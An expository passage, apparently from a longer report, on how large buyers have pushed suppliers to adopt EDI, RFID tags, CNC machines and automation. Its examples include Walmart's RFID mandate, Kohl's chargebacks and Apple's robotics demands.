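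The model also predicts that suppliers that adopt EDI will take business from those that don't, leaving fewer, larger suppliers. Wang and Seidmann offer this as one explanation of why many companies cut their number of suppliers after introducing EDI. A manager at a video and print company studied by Iacovou and colleagues feared instead that EDI would have a "levelling effect", with smaller competitors winning government orders on price once personal contact mattered less.

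### Persuasion, subsidy and threat

Iacovou and colleagues describe three ways for a large firm to get a small one to adopt electronic data interchange (EDI). The large firm can recommend it by explaining its benefits, promise a reward such as discounts or free software, or threaten to end the relationship. In the summer of 1993 they interviewed managers at seven suppliers to the government of British Columbia, which planned to have its own EDI system working by 1996. All seven suppliers had fewer than 200 employees.

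Five of the seven did not yet have EDI. Three depended heavily on the government and were willing to adopt EDI. The other two made less than 8% of their sales to the government and wanted EDI only if they had to have it. A food wholesaler that made 20% of its sales to the government saw little advantage in the technology but was willing to adopt it to keep the account. A tiny engineering firm with annual sales of about $250,000 and no fax machine was also willing to adopt it to keep the account, although its owner did expect EDI to save time and money. These responses are what the compliance inequality would predict. But all five planned to run EDI on a stand-alone computer and print the messages, so the government's power would have brought it more connected suppliers without making them much more efficient.

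One of the two firms that already had EDI was an office-furniture dealer. The company that supplied 60% of its purchases had installed and maintained the system, trained the staff and awarded credit points for using it. The dealer's salespeople could turn their office layouts directly into orders, which reduced the need for clerks and, according to the manager, eliminated errors. The supplier's help was not the only reason for these results, since the dealer already had a mainframe computer and five computer staff.

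A buyer can also combine a subsidy with a threat. In a 1990 article headlined "Sears Puts Foot Down, Insists on EDI Ability", the trade paper *Computerworld* reported that Sears offered suppliers free training and EDI software worth $3,000.

Seven firms are too few to settle much, and the five without EDI were only describing their plans. A later survey of senior purchasing managers, *Empirical Test of an EDI Adoption Model*, found that a firm's readiness, the benefits it expected and outside pressure each helped predict whether it intended to adopt EDI.

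Pressure from a buyer may get suppliers to connect but discourage them from sharing more information later. Hart and Saunders (1997), in *Power and Trust*, argued that electronic data interchange (EDI) gives outsiders easier access to a firm's information, so a supplier that connects under threat feels exposed. It will resist sending other kinds of information, such as stock levels or production plans, that the two firms would need to share to coordinate better. If the buyer uses the introduction of EDI to build trust, the supplier is more willing to change how it works.

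*Emerging Electronic Partnerships* (1998) found that suppliers exchanged fewer electronic data interchange (EDI) messages, and fewer types of message, when the customer had more power. When there was more trust, they used more types but didn't exchange more messages overall. *Effects of Relational Factors and Channel Climate on EDI Usage* (Son, Narasimhan and Riggins, 2005) surveyed 233 suppliers with EDI links to a large US home-improvement retailer. Suppliers that had received more EDI support from the retailer used EDI more, in both volume and variety, but the retailer's use of power made no such difference.

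These results don't prove that threats backfire, because a buyer may put the most pressure on the suppliers that use EDI least, which would produce the same negative correlation. Son and colleagues also surveyed only suppliers that had already connected, so they could not tell how many had done so because of a threat. The evidence fits the view that a buyer's power is effective in getting suppliers to adopt EDI but not in getting them to use it well, though the evidence about adoption is stronger.

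Studies of car suppliers found a similar split. In *The use of EDI for interorganisational co‐operation and co‐ordination*, a survey of 116 Spanish suppliers, EDI adopters reported more outside pressure than non-adopters, while the heaviest users were those that saw strategic benefits in it. Just Auto's 1999 industry survey, *Industry characteristics*, found that suppliers did 60% of their business by EDI, but that half of their sites still needed to integrate customers' messages better.

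### How far the demand travelled down the chain

Carmakers gain more if their suppliers' suppliers also use EDI, because a missing spring can hold up a car seat and a missing seat can hold up a car. *EDI performance in the automotive supply chain* (Rassameethes, Kurokawa and LeBlanc, 2000), which surveyed US tier-one suppliers, found that carmakers were directing these suppliers to use EDI, but that the suppliers had been unable to make their own suppliers do the same.

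Kurokawa and Manabe surveyed 76 US suppliers in 1999 and 93 Japanese suppliers in 2000. Only 42% of the American firms used EDI with their own suppliers, compared with 69% of the Japanese firms. Of five common types of EDI message, the American firms used about four with their customers and the Japanese firms about three, but both used only about two with their suppliers. Response rates were only 11% in the US and 25% in Japan, and the firms keenest on EDI may have been the most likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower.

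Kurokawa and Manabe then looked at which firms had passed EDI down the chain. In the two countries combined, firms that sold to only a few customers were more likely to use EDI with their own suppliers, but they did not use more types of message. US firms that had invested in their suppliers, for example by buying special equipment for them or owning shares in them, used more types. More frequent deliveries were associated with more use of EDI in the US but less in Japan. One likely reason is that many Japanese firms already used kanban, a system of cards that show when a factory needs more parts, which serves some of the same purposes.

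Tier-two firms had good reasons to resist. Earlier research cited by Kurokawa and Manabe found that they expected high costs and few benefits, and thought most of the gains would go to their customers. Managers in the industry also complained of "translation hell", because carmakers and tier-one suppliers each tended to force their own system on the firms below them. Grocery manufacturers had avoided this fragmentation by agreeing on the UPC. Running several systems seems to have been expensive. When Honda replaced its several EDI systems with one for 370 suppliers in 2001, the suppliers' EDI costs reportedly fell by 40%.

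### Charges for faulty messages

A supplier that has connected to a retailer's ordering system can still send shipping notices late or with errors. Suppliers know that a retailer won't reasonably drop them over one bad message, so retailers deduct money instead. The US department-store chain Kohl's publishes its charges in its *Vendor Compliance Schedule of Charges* (2026). Kohl's grades suppliers from A to F on their performance over the past 12 months, and the charge for each shipment of an order depends on the grade.

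| Fault | Grade A | Grade C | Grade F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice arrives after 6 a.m. on the day after shipping | $50 | $150 | $250 |
| The notice arrives after the goods (added to other charges) | $100 | $300 | $500 |
| The supplier sends no notice | $100 | $300 | $700 |

A wrong shipping date costs a supplier $1,000. A new supplier pays $500 a month if it hasn't tested its shipping notices and completed the other onboarding steps within 90 days. Disputing a charge without evidence costs another $150.

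Kohl's describes these as handling charges, and a missing notice does create work, because warehouse staff have to record the goods by hand. But that work is presumably the same whichever supplier forgot the notice, and an F supplier pays seven times as much as an A supplier, so the charges are at least partly penalties. They are easy to enforce because the retailer's computer records when each notice arrives. A small, near-certain deduction can influence a supplier more than a remote chance of losing the account.

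In its September 2025 schedule, Kohl's set a standard charge of $150 per shipment when wrong data in an advance shipping notice (ASN) caused delays. By June 2026, it had added $3 per carton, so the same mistake on a shipment of 200 cartons now costs $750. Suppliers that type their notices by hand probably make more of these mistakes, so the increase gives them a new reason to integrate their systems or hire a specialist firm to send the messages. Other retailers have similar lists of charges. Boot Barn, a US boot and western clothing chain, has a section on "EDI & ASN Chargebacks".

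### Requirements in 2025 and 2026

Large buyers still require electronic data interchange (EDI), about half a century after its introduction. Cummins, a US engine maker, requires all its suppliers to use it. Kohl's *EDI Requirements for Factory Direct Vendors* requires foreign factories that sell directly to the retailer to set up an EDI connection. Its *Landed/POE Shipment Requirements* (2026) requires suppliers that import full containers of goods themselves to test their shipping notices at least 30 days before the first shipping date on the order.

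Walmart has been moving its US import suppliers to the X12 format. Those that already use EDIFACT, an international format, have to test and certify their systems again. In its *EDI FAQs*, Walmart tells suppliers that the change will make them more efficient "even if it involves a cost". It says the cost will depend on the approach they choose, and doesn't offer to pay it. The requirement is less strict for suppliers that aren't ready, which can download their orders by hand from a website while they discuss with Walmart when to adopt EDI.

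Car-parts makers are still trying to bring their own suppliers into electronic data interchange (EDI). Forvia, a large French tier-one supplier, updated its EDI instructions in October 2025 and issued a guide for connecting outside suppliers in November. These documents don't show how many tier-two firms follow the instructions, or how many of the firms that do still print the messages and retype them.

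## Walmart's radio-tag requirement of 2003

Barcodes and EDI became routine in retailing. In 2003 Walmart tried to get its suppliers to put radio tags on pallets and cases, but by 2009 it had largely given up. *Radio-frequency identification* (RFID) uses tags that a reader can detect without a line of sight, so workers don't have to find each label and point a scanner at it.

### How tags and readers work

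The tags Walmart wanted were typically the size of a credit card and contained a microchip and an antenna, but no battery. *Despite Wal-Mart's Edict, Radio Tags Will Take Time* (Feder, 2004) explained that a tag uses energy from the reader's signal to send back a code that identifies the goods. A computer records the code, the time and the reader's location. *Does RFID Reduce Out of Stocks?* (Hardgrave, Waller and Miller, 2005) notes that a reader can detect hundreds of tags a second, so in principle it can register a whole pallet as it rolls through a door.

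Walmart's system recorded the movements of one tagged case without anyone having to scan it. The case reached a distribution centre on August 4 and left for a store on August 9. Two days later staff took it onto the sales floor, and 48 minutes after that a reader at the box crusher detected the tag, so Walmart could assume that the contents were on the shelf.

Metal reflects radio waves and water absorbs them. A tag on a case of canned soup or bottled shampoo may receive too little energy to respond, or its signal may not reach the reader, especially from the middle of a pallet. In early 2005 Walmart's stores detected 90% to 98% of the cases that came off the truck one at a time, but only about 60% of those stacked on pallets, according to RFID Journal's *Wal-Mart Tackles Out-of-Stocks* (2005). Forrester, a research firm, advised Walmart to limit its requirement to products with little metal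 or liquid, which would have excluded much of a supermarket's stock.

### From the announcement to the stall

In June 2003 Linda Dillman, Walmart's chief information officer, announced that the company's top 100 suppliers would have to start tagging pallets and cases in January 2005. In August a spokesman added that every supplier would have to do so by the end of 2006, according to the timeline in Gilmore's *RFID in the Supply Chain* (2018).

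Walmart then softened the terms. In November 2003 it limited the first stage to goods going to three distribution centres in Texas. Food Engineering's *Wal-Mart shows flexibility with RFID mandate* reports that Walmart also negotiated with suppliers and did not insist on tags for every product. Schuman's *Wal-Mart Gives Suppliers RFID Holiday Gift* (2004) reports that in December 2004 Walmart let suppliers delay their start until early February, partly because some had ordered their tags too late.

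By then 37 other suppliers had volunteered to join the top 100. Dillman expected the average supplier to tag about 65% of what it sent to the three centres, but Feder reported that only 40 suppliers would tag everything and that some would tag as little as 2%. Kara Romanow, an analyst who followed the programme, told Schuman that small suppliers with few products were raising the average. Romanow thought most suppliers would tag two to ten products, sometimes a single product in several colours or flavours.

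Walmart had hoped to equip as many as 12 of its roughly 130 distribution centres with RFID by January 2006, but it stopped at five. Four years after the announcement, only about 600 of its 60,000 suppliers had joined the programme, according to Baseline's *Wal-Mart’s Faltering RFID Initiative*. Simon Langford, who ran it, said in RFID Journal's *Wal-Mart, Suppliers Affirm RFID Benefits* (2007) that the company had switched its effort to stores, where the technology brought benefits sooner.

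In October 2007 Walmart largely dropped the general requirement and turned to promotional displays and to Sam's Club, its chain of warehouse stores. In January 2008 it announced its first charges for missing tags. Suppliers would pay $2 for each untagged pallet they sent to one Sam's Club distribution centre or the stores it served, rising to $3 in 2009. In January 2009 Walmart instead cut the charge to 12 cents. A month later Procter & Gamble, one of the first eight suppliers to test the tags, ended its trial of tagged displays.

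### What suppliers spent, and why they got so little for it

Estimates of suppliers' spending differ widely. eWeek's *Grasping Product Movement, Tighter Collaboration with RFID* (2005) cites a study by the consultancy ARC, in which about 40% of Walmart's top 100 suppliers had spent $1 million to $2 million each and another 25% had spent $500,000 to $1 million. These percentages seem to come from a survey that Collins described in *‘Slap and Ship’ Drives Automation* (2004), which covered only 24 firms, 19 of them Walmart suppliers. The 40% may therefore represent about eight companies.

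AMR Research (2004) put the cost of compliance at $1 million to $3 million per supplier, or $250 million in total. RFID Journal's *Suppliers Meet Mandate Frugally* (2005) reports a lower average of $500,000, which the consultancy Incucomm based on about 200 interviews. Even if the volunteers had spent nothing, Incucomm's figure would imply an average of only $685,000 for the top 100 suppliers.

The three firms did agree that many suppliers were spending as little as they could. A common method was "slap and ship", in which workers stuck tags on cases bound for Walmart just before loading them and the supplier changed nothing else. Incucomm found that 24% of suppliers had hired an outside firm to set up such a system, and that nearly half had built a minimal one themselves. ARC called the phrase unfair in *ARC study reveals more automation, process variation* (Supply & Demand Chain Executive,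 2005). In its survey, 16% of warehouse projects used the tags to automate some task, such as moving cartons to the loading dock.

In slap and ship, the supplier meets the buyer's demand but attaches the tags after the goods have passed through its own factory and warehouse, so the tags can't help it run either one. Some suppliers had done much the same with EDI, printing electronic orders and typing them in again.

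Walmart sent suppliers the tag readings from its own buildings within 30 minutes. To use them, a supplier had to connect them to its stock and production systems, and AMR Research estimated that a full system would cost $13 million to $23 million. That was a lot to pay for data on a handful of products passing through three distribution centres. Bayer was one of the companies that tried to use the data, but its project manager still told eWeek that compliance in itself was "nothing more than a significant tax on your business".

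ARC calculated that a company shipping 50 million cases a year to Walmart, at 20 cents a tag, would spend $10 million on tags, about $1 million on equipment and $500,000 on labour to comply fully. It would save about $1.5 million a year, partly through lower charges from the retailer. The company could instead tag a few products and stay on good terms with Walmart for a small part of the cost of full compliance. Suppliers that did this reduced c in the compliance inequality without raising p.

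### The test in 24 stores

Walmart paid the University of Arkansas to find out whether the tags reduced empty shelves. Hardgrave and colleagues chose 12 stores at random from the 104 that had tag readers, and matched them with 12 stores that had none but were similar in location, size and sales. From February to September 2005, a contractor walked the aisles of all 24 stores every day and recorded the empty spaces.

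The stores with readers used the tags to make automatic lists of goods to fetch from the back room. For example, if staff had filled a shelf with two cases of eight jars and the tills had since recorded 12 sales, the computer calculated that four jars were left. If the tag records showed another case in the back room, it added the product to the list. Without tags, staff had to notice the gap themselves and then search for the case.

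The study followed 4,554 tagged products. The table shows the average number of them that were out of stock.

| Period | Stores with readers | Stores without readers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the automatic lists | 474 | 408 |
| Lists of up to 10 products per department a day | 399 | 406 |
| Lists with no limit | 352 | 387 |
| Change from first to last period | −26% | −5% |

Hardgrave and colleagues subtracted one change from the other and credited RFID with a reduction of about 21%. DC Velocity (2006) reported a later analysis of the data that put the reduction at 30% on average and 62% for products that sold 6 to 15 units a day.

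Walmart's payment and Langford's co-authorship of the published results (Hardgrave, Langford and colleagues, 2008) are reasons for caution. The data also have problems. Five of the 12 stores with readers stopped receiving tagged goods during the study, so the figures in the table cover only seven stores and their matches. Those seven began with 16% more empty spaces than the others, which gave them more room to improve.

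A second comparison, within the stores that had readers, partly addresses this. Empty spaces there fell by about 5.1 a week for tagged products but by only 1.2 for similar untagged ones. Neither the store staff nor the contractor knew which products the study was following. A general improvement in those stores would have helped both groups. The untagged products also did about as well as products in the stores without readers, so staff don't seem to have neglected them to work through the lists.

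The effect on shelves was therefore probably real. But the study did not measure sales, profits or the cost of the tags, so it can't show that the requirement was worth its cost, especially for suppliers. It also tested only one use of RFID, in the back rooms of stores, and did not measure the savings many people had expected in warehouses and factories.

### The Defense Department's requirement

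The US Department of Defense also told suppliers to start tagging in January 2005, although its contract clause took effect only that November and at first covered just two depots. In 2008 the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requiring Radio Frequency Identification in Contracts for Supplies* examined shipments at four depots. The clause was missing from 23 of the 220 contracts that should have contained it. Suppliers on 84 (43%) of the other 197 contracts sent goods without tags. The auditors picked the shipments by judgement, not at random, so the rate for all suppliers may differ.

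Until February 2008 the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the depots, could not easily tell which suppliers were leaving off the tags. Companies that bid through its automated system had to say whether they would comply, and the agency excluded those that said no. This was close to *self-attestation*, in which a supplier signs a statement that it meets a requirement. The agency had no procedure for checking the answers. At two of the four depots the readers were not recording tags, and the staff didn't know until the auditors told them.

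The Defense Department gained little from the shipments that did carry tags. In 2005 it had forecast that RFID would save $70 million to $1.8 billion over six years, but the armed services thought this too optimistic because it relied largely on data from private companies. GAO's *Defense Logistics*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a trial in Alaska and California that cost more than $27 million. Officials at three of its four sites said they had seen no benefit yet because the readers were not connected to their supply systems.

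The department nevertheless extended the requirement to many more sites in 2011. It removed the clause in October 2022, citing "the use of more cost-effective technologies" (Federal Register, 2022). The department estimated that the clause still applied to about 5,200 contractors.

### Why Walmart's requirement failed

The price of the tags explains a lot, at least for cheap goods. Suppose a case of groceries sells for $20, so that ARC's example company has sales of $1 billion from its 50 million cases. Hardgrave and colleagues cite an estimate that empty shelves cost suppliers 2.6% of their sales, or $26 million in this example. If tags cut that loss by 21%, the company would sell about $5.5 million more and earn $1.4 million from it, at a profit of 25 cents on each extra dollar. Adding ARC's $1.5 million in savings and subtracting $500,000 for labour leaves $2.4 million a year. Once it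 had bought the equipment, the company could therefore afford just under 5 cents a tag, when tags cost 20 cents.

Even if Walmart had gained twice as much as the supplier from fuller shelves and given it all to the supplier, the supplier could have afforded only about 10 cents. The requirement would then have wasted money no matter who paid. These assumptions are rough, but the result depends mostly on the value of the case. For a case worth $200, the supplier alone could have afforded 29 cents. AMR Research recommended at the time that companies start with goods such as electronics, DVDs and expensive clothing.

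The technology's immaturity is a weaker explanation, because the automatic lists worked in 2005 even though Walmart's stores missed many tags. But it did give suppliers a good reason to wait. In April 2006 Walmart announced that it would stop accepting the first generation of tags after June, so a supplier that had stocked up early couldn't use its remaining tags on Walmart's orders after that date.

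Suppliers could also gain from the tags. Campbell Soup tagged its promotional displays and used Walmart's data to find stores that had left them in the back room. Its chief information officer told RFID Journal that stores which put a display out late sold perhaps 25% less of the product. But Campbell could gain only if someone at the store then moved the display. According to Gilmore, Procter & Gamble implied when it ended its trial that Walmart was not acting on the information. Balocco, Miragliotta and colleagues (2011), in *RFId adoption in the FMCG supply chain*, concluded that tagging cases of everyday goods would require more reliable readers and an agreement among companies on how to share the profits.

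Walmart's slow installation made the tags even less useful. The company had readers in five of 130 distribution centres at that stage, so a supplier that shipped nationwide would have learned nothing about most of its deliveries. Even a complete installation might not have been enough. ARC thought a supplier should move tagging from the warehouse to the factory, where tags could help run production, only once it tagged 40% to 60% of its goods. Many large suppliers sent only 20% to 30% of their goods to Walmart, so they needed other retailers to ask for tags too, which is a network effect. Target, Albertsons and Best Buy had announced plans, but a consultant quoted in Schuman's *The RFID Hype Effect* (2006) said that around the summer of 2005, retailers "stopped asking about RFID".

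Some suppliers doubted that Walmart would enforce its demand until Dillman set out the details at a meeting in June 2004. Fear of losing the account then made nearly all of the top 100 suppliers do something. Incucomm estimated that four or five did nothing, and there is no sign that Walmart dropped any of them. Walmart took four and a half years to announce a charge for missing tags, and the 12 cents it settled on was its own estimate of what it would cost Sam's Club to attach the tag. At that price, a supplier could leave its pallets untagged and pay Sam's Club to tag them.

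Stricter enforcement would have put tags on more cases, but it would not have raised the value of a tag on a case of soup to 20 cents. Walmart probably didn't carry out its threat because dropping a supplier like Procter & Gamble would have cost it far more than going without the tags.

### How the tags came back

Retailers returned to RFID by tagging individual items of clothing. IEEE Spectrum's *Walmart to Track Clothing with RFID Tags* reported that in 2010 Walmart planned a trial in which staff would use handheld readers to see which sizes of tagged garments needed restocking. The department-store chain Macy's had begun a trial the year before at one of its Bloomingdale's stores in New York. *Can RFID save brick-and-mortar retailers after all?* (O'Connor, 2014) reports that Macy's could count its stock only once or twice a year with barcodes, but up to 24 times a year with tags. Macy's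 needed accurate counts because its website showed customers what each store had.

Hardgrave told O'Connor that, in hindsight, it "almost seems silly" to have started with the supply chain. Many warehouses already had so few errors that tags could barely improve them, whereas shops were chaotic. Clothes also suit the technology because they contain little metal or liquid, and they come in so many sizes and colours that staff easily lose track of them. A tag that costs a few cents adds little to the price of a shirt.

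The retailer also went first this time. Macy's tagged almost everything in the trial store itself, and then began installing readers in all 850 of its stores. It didn't greatly increase the number of suppliers it asked to attach tags until 2014, about five years after the trial began. It planned to have half the suppliers of its regularly restocked goods doing so by the end of that summer. Those suppliers were joining a system that already worked, as Kmart's suppliers had with barcodes in 1983.

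In 2022 Walmart extended its tagging requirement from clothing to general merchandise, including toys, electronics and home goods. In October 2025 it began extending tagging to fresh food, where moisture and cold had made tags unreliable. Walmart (2025) announced that it had worked with the label maker Avery Dennison on a tag that works in refrigerated meat cabinets, and that it would also use tags in its bakery and deli departments. Staff can read use-by dates electronically and mark down food before it expires. The announcement includes no figures for the waste this avoids.

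Walmart has returned to tagging cases, now for clothing. RFID世界网's *沃尔玛试点服装外箱RFID标准化追踪，标签需求量有望进一步扩容* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with the clothing maker Hanes, the results of which GS1 US published in July 2026. The trial covered 30,000 cartons holding 500,000 garments. Readers detected 99.9998% of the tags in distribution centres and 97% in stores. The distribution-centre figure is equivalent to one missed tag in 500,000, so it probably refers to garments, not cartons. The carton labels also carry a QR code that warehouses without RFID readers can scan. Walmart has not set a date for making the carton tags compulsory.

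## Machine tools and robots in suppliers' factories

Some buyers have also influenced which machines suppliers use to make their goods. These machines can cost far more than the barcodes, electronic orders and radio tags used to record shipments. Around 1990, a conventional machine tool for cutting metal cost $10,000 to $30,000. One with *computer numerical control* (CNC), which follows a program and can switch quickly from one part to another, cost $250,000 to $1 million.

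US firms were slow to buy programmable machine tools. In 1987, these made up only 11% of the machine tools in US metalworking, compared with 30% in Japan in 1985. The economist Susan Helper thought that the way US carmakers treated their suppliers was partly to blame.

### Longer contracts and investment in machines

In spring 1989, Helper sent a questionnaire to nearly every tier-one supplier of cars and light trucks in the United States, and 499 (47%) replied. Each supplier answered for one customer and one typical product. *Supplier Relations and Adoption of New Technology* (Helper 1997, revised from a 1995 working paper) analyses about 300 respondents that knew of computer numerical control (CNC) and thought it suited their product.

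Some suppliers had strong technical reasons to use CNC because they made complex parts in small batches, paid high wages and were good at introducing new processes. Helper estimated that such a supplier had a 48% chance of using CNC without any commitment from its customer, and a 62% chance with a one-year contract. A supplier with $25 million in sales and a four-year contract was almost as likely to use CNC as one ten times larger with a one-year contract.

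The size of the effect is uncertain. Helper reports that, for a supplier that was average in every respect, six more months of contract brought a rise of 17 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 14 points from a full year. Carmakers may also have given longer contracts to better suppliers. Helper allowed for this by including suppliers' ratings of their own skill and by removing the part of contract length that technical factors could explain. The link remained, but a single survey can't show whether the contract or the machine came first.

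Helper's interviews suggest that the length of a supplier's contract sometimes influenced whether it bought CNC machines. Tenneco Automotive's chief executive, Jack Reilly, said that a five-year contract with Ford was crucial to the company's decision to install them for making exhaust systems. A small metal-stamping firm in Indiana, by contrast, never had a contract longer than a year, and its sales manager thought its role was "to keep the other suppliers honest". The firm had needed two years to find a few thousand dollars for a lunch room, so buying a CNC machine was out of the question.

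### Price cuts after the machine is paid for

Suppose a machine costs a supplier $500,000 and will save $800,000 over its life, leaving a gain of $300,000 for the supplier and the buyer to share. Unless they agree on terms in advance, the buyer can demand a lower price once the supplier has paid for the machine. This is known as the hold-up problem. If the supplier expects that they will split the savings equally, it won't buy the machine, because it would get back only $400,000 and lose $100,000.

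In Helper's model, the supplier invests if

s × G > k × I

where G is the total saving, I is the cost of the machine, s is the share of the saving that the supplier keeps, and k is the share of the cost that it pays. For the two firms together, the machine is worth buying whenever G is greater than I. The supplier will make the same choice if s and k are equal. A buyer can bring them closer by paying for part of the machine, or by signing a contract that lets the supplier keep more of the saving.

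| Arrangement | Supplier pays | Supplier keeps | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement in advance | $500,000 | $400,000 | −$100,000 |
| The buyer pays for half the machine | $250,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| A long contract lets the supplier keep 75% of the saving | $500,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |

A CNC machine can make parts for many customers, but a supplier that loses a carmaker needs time to find new work for the machine, so it is still exposed to this kind of pressure. The average firm in the survey would have lost at least 20% of its sales if it had lost one of the three big US carmakers as a customer.

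A long contract can include price cuts. In return for a five-year deal, Tenneco agreed to lower its prices by 5% a year, so Ford would pay about 19% less in the fifth year than in the first. Tenneco knew this before it bought the machines, so it could work out whether they would still be profitable.

Buyers often have a reason to refuse such contracts even when the buyer and supplier together would gain. Carmakers frequently change the design of a part, and a supplier with a long contract can charge heavily for the change. A carmaker with high profits may therefore prefer less efficient suppliers that it can easily replace. Helper, Martins and Seamans describe a later example in *Who Profits from Industry 4.0?*. In the 1980s and 1990s, US and European carmakers began to let large suppliers design and build whole sections of a car, such as the instrument panel. They backed away when they realized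 the change was costing them.

### Apple's automation requirement

In September 2025 the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes reported that Apple had made automation a "precondition for securing orders" and that suppliers would have to pay for the equipment themselves. According to 9to5Mac's *As Apple pushes for automation upgrades, supply chain partners face higher costs*, the demand covered the iPhone, iPad, Apple Watch and Mac. DigiTimes gave US tariffs as the main reason for the demand, which came as Apple was moving some production out of China. MacRumors' *Apple Demands Suppliers Switch to Robotics for Manufacturing* (2025) adds that Apple wanted to depend less on labour and to keep quality the same across factories in different countries.

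Apple had often bought machines for its suppliers or advanced them the money, according to heise online's *Apple wants more robots in production*. The new terms were reportedly already reducing some suppliers' profits, because the equipment was expensive and installing it disrupted production.

All reports of the 2025 requirement go back to DigiTimes, which cited unnamed "supply chain sources". Repetition by other sites doesn't make the story more certain. Neither 9to5Mac nor MacRumors mentions a required level of automation, a method of checking it or a supplier that lost orders.

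An earlier report makes the story more plausible, though it also rests largely on unnamed sources. In June 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Sabih Khan, then Apple's senior vice president of operations, had told managers to cut the number of workers on iPhone final assembly lines by up to 50% over the next few years. 9to5Mac's *Apple wants to replace 50% of iPhone final assembly line workers* (2024) says the order came soon after workers clashed with police in November 2022 outside the main iPhone plant of the Taiwanese company Foxconn, Apple's largest assembler. Apple also acted because suppliers were finding it harder to recruit workers, especially in China, according to heise online's *Apple wants to automate iPhone production*.

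Apple now revived some of these automation projects, which it had shelved because of their high initial cost. The machinery could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Apple pressed some suppliers to pay for it, with mixed success. This was at least a year before DigiTimes described such payment as a condition of getting orders. Apple may approve projects at a supplier's expense that it would reject at its own, which could explain the revival, but the unrest and the labour shortage may also have made automation more valuable.

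Suppose an assembler spends $100 million on machines that save it $40 million a year in wages. If it keeps all the savings, it recovers its money in two and a half years. If Apple demands a price cut after the first year equal to three-quarters of the annual savings, the assembler needs seven years to recover its money. A multi-year contract would reduce this risk, but neither 9to5Mac nor MacRumors mentions one.

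The supplier also takes the risk that a machine won't work well enough. Apple planned to use machines to install buttons and other components on the iPhone 16, but cancelled this because of too many defects. If suppliers buy the equipment, they could be left with machines that Apple no longer wants, much as some of Walmart's suppliers were left with outdated radio tags.

### Signs from 2026

The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Apple checks the weekly working hours of many of its suppliers' employees. The number of employees covered fell from 1.6 million in 2022 to 1.4 million in 2023, and was still over 1.4 million in Apple (2025) and in Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2026). These totals include workers who don't assemble iPhones, so the number on the assembly lines could have fallen, but the totals show no sign of a large cut since 2023.

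Assembling iPhones still takes many people. In July, Chen's *Apple reportedly ramps up iPhone 18 production as Foxconn hiring surges* (2026) described a rush to recruit workers for the new model. In August, more than 150 buses a day were carrying workers to Foxconn's factory near Chennai, India, according to MacDailyNews' *How Apple and India built an alternative iPhone production hub* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story.

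Apple also runs an academy in Detroit with Michigan State University that gives small and medium-sized US companies free training and support in using AI and other smart manufacturing methods. More than 140 companies had benefited by the time of Apple's 2026 report. The training makes automation easier to adopt, but companies still have to pay for any robots they buy.

Apple's hold over Foxconn may be weakening. *Foxconn used to make half its revenue from Apple* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports that Apple's share of Foxconn's revenue, long about half, has dropped below 29%. The 29% seems to be the share of revenue from all consumer electronics from April to June 2026, which the German article *Apples größter iPhone-Zulieferer sattelt auf KI um* compares with 51% for AI servers. Apple's share fell because server revenue grew, not because iPhone sales fell. Foxconn would therefore lose about as much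 profit as before if Apple took its orders elsewhere, but it could survive the loss more easily. It could also spend its money on server factories instead of iPhone robots.

### Whether suppliers come out ahead

Suppliers may accept costly demands because a large customer brings other benefits. Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez (2022), in *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains*, measured these benefits in Costa Rica using tax records from 2008 to 2017, which cover nearly all sales between registered firms worth more than about $4,200 a year. Between 2010 and 2015, 3,697 local firms sold to a multinational for the first time. On average, they had 17 workers, and that customer accounted for 19% of their sales in the year of the first sale.

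Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues compared the new suppliers with other firms in the same industry and province, including firms that never sold to a multinational. The two groups had followed similar trends before the first sale. Four years after it, the new suppliers had 33% higher sales and 26% more workers than they would otherwise have had. Their productivity was 4% to 9% higher, whereas Basker and Simcoe found no such gain among manufacturers that registered for barcodes.

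In the first year, sales to all other customers fell by 19%, probably because the firms didn't have the capacity to serve everyone. By the fourth year, those sales were 20% higher than before. First orders of similar size from the government, large local firms or local exporters did not bring such strong and lasting gains, so more demand alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

A firm that was about to improve anyway might have been more likely to win a multinational's order. To test this, the study used a government programme that scored local firms and gave multinationals shortlists of comparable candidates. It compared the shortlisted firms that won orders with those that did not and found similar results, though the sample was small.

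In a survey for the same study, most of the suppliers interviewed in person said they had made deals with multinationals at a loss, particularly early on, and suppliers reported doing most of the work of adapting. More than two-thirds of those that had received help from their first multinational customer said the customer expected the same or lower prices in return, sometimes for better quality. So buyers do press for lower prices after suppliers improve, but the suppliers still grew on average.

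Apple's assemblers can't count on the same productivity gains, because the Costa Rican firms took on a new customer, while a company that already makes iPhones may buy robots just to keep its existing orders. The gains in Costa Rica were also larger for firms whose first multinational customer was smaller. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues suggest that larger multinationals invest less in local suppliers because they have more bargaining power. If so, suppliers may gain least from the buyers best able to impose a mandate.

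### What happens to suppliers' workers

Automation has removed some assembly jobs. People in Apple's supply chain told The Information that automation had eliminated thousands of positions in China, and an employee at one iPhone manufacturer said that some processes needed up to 30% fewer workers. But plans for robots are a poor guide to total employment. Huddleston (2014) reported in *Apple supplier reportedly using robots to help build iPhone 6* that Foxconn expected to use about 10,000 robots. Twelve years later, Foxconn was still hiring large numbers of people for each new iPhone.

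Employment at the Costa Rican suppliers grew because their sales grew, but the work also changed. In the survey, 44% of suppliers had hired more highly skilled workers after their first deal with a multinational, and 27% had made existing staff work harder. Suppliers that used CNC machines had to hire programmers or retrain machinists who had relied on manual dexterity. Apple's courses for suppliers' employees now include maintaining automated equipment.

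There is little direct evidence that robots or AI spread from customers to suppliers the way EDI did. Researchers studying car suppliers have looked more at how these firms organize automation. In *Digital Transformation of the Italian and US Automotive Supply Chains*, Colombari, Geuna and colleagues found two approaches in both Italy and the US. "Taylorist" firms separate planning from manual work, while "pragmatic" firms rely more on what workers know about their own machines.

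Helper and colleagues argue that manufacturers will keep more of the gains from automation if they train and trust their workers to solve problems with it. Otherwise, more of the money will go to outside firms that sell automation advice and data analysis. A manager at a large carmaker told them about an inspection camera that sometimes rejected good products because the factory's skylights gave it too little light on cloudy days when the sun was at a certain angle. People in the building could see the pattern, but an analyst elsewhere would have struggled to find it in the data.

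## AI that customers require their contractors to use

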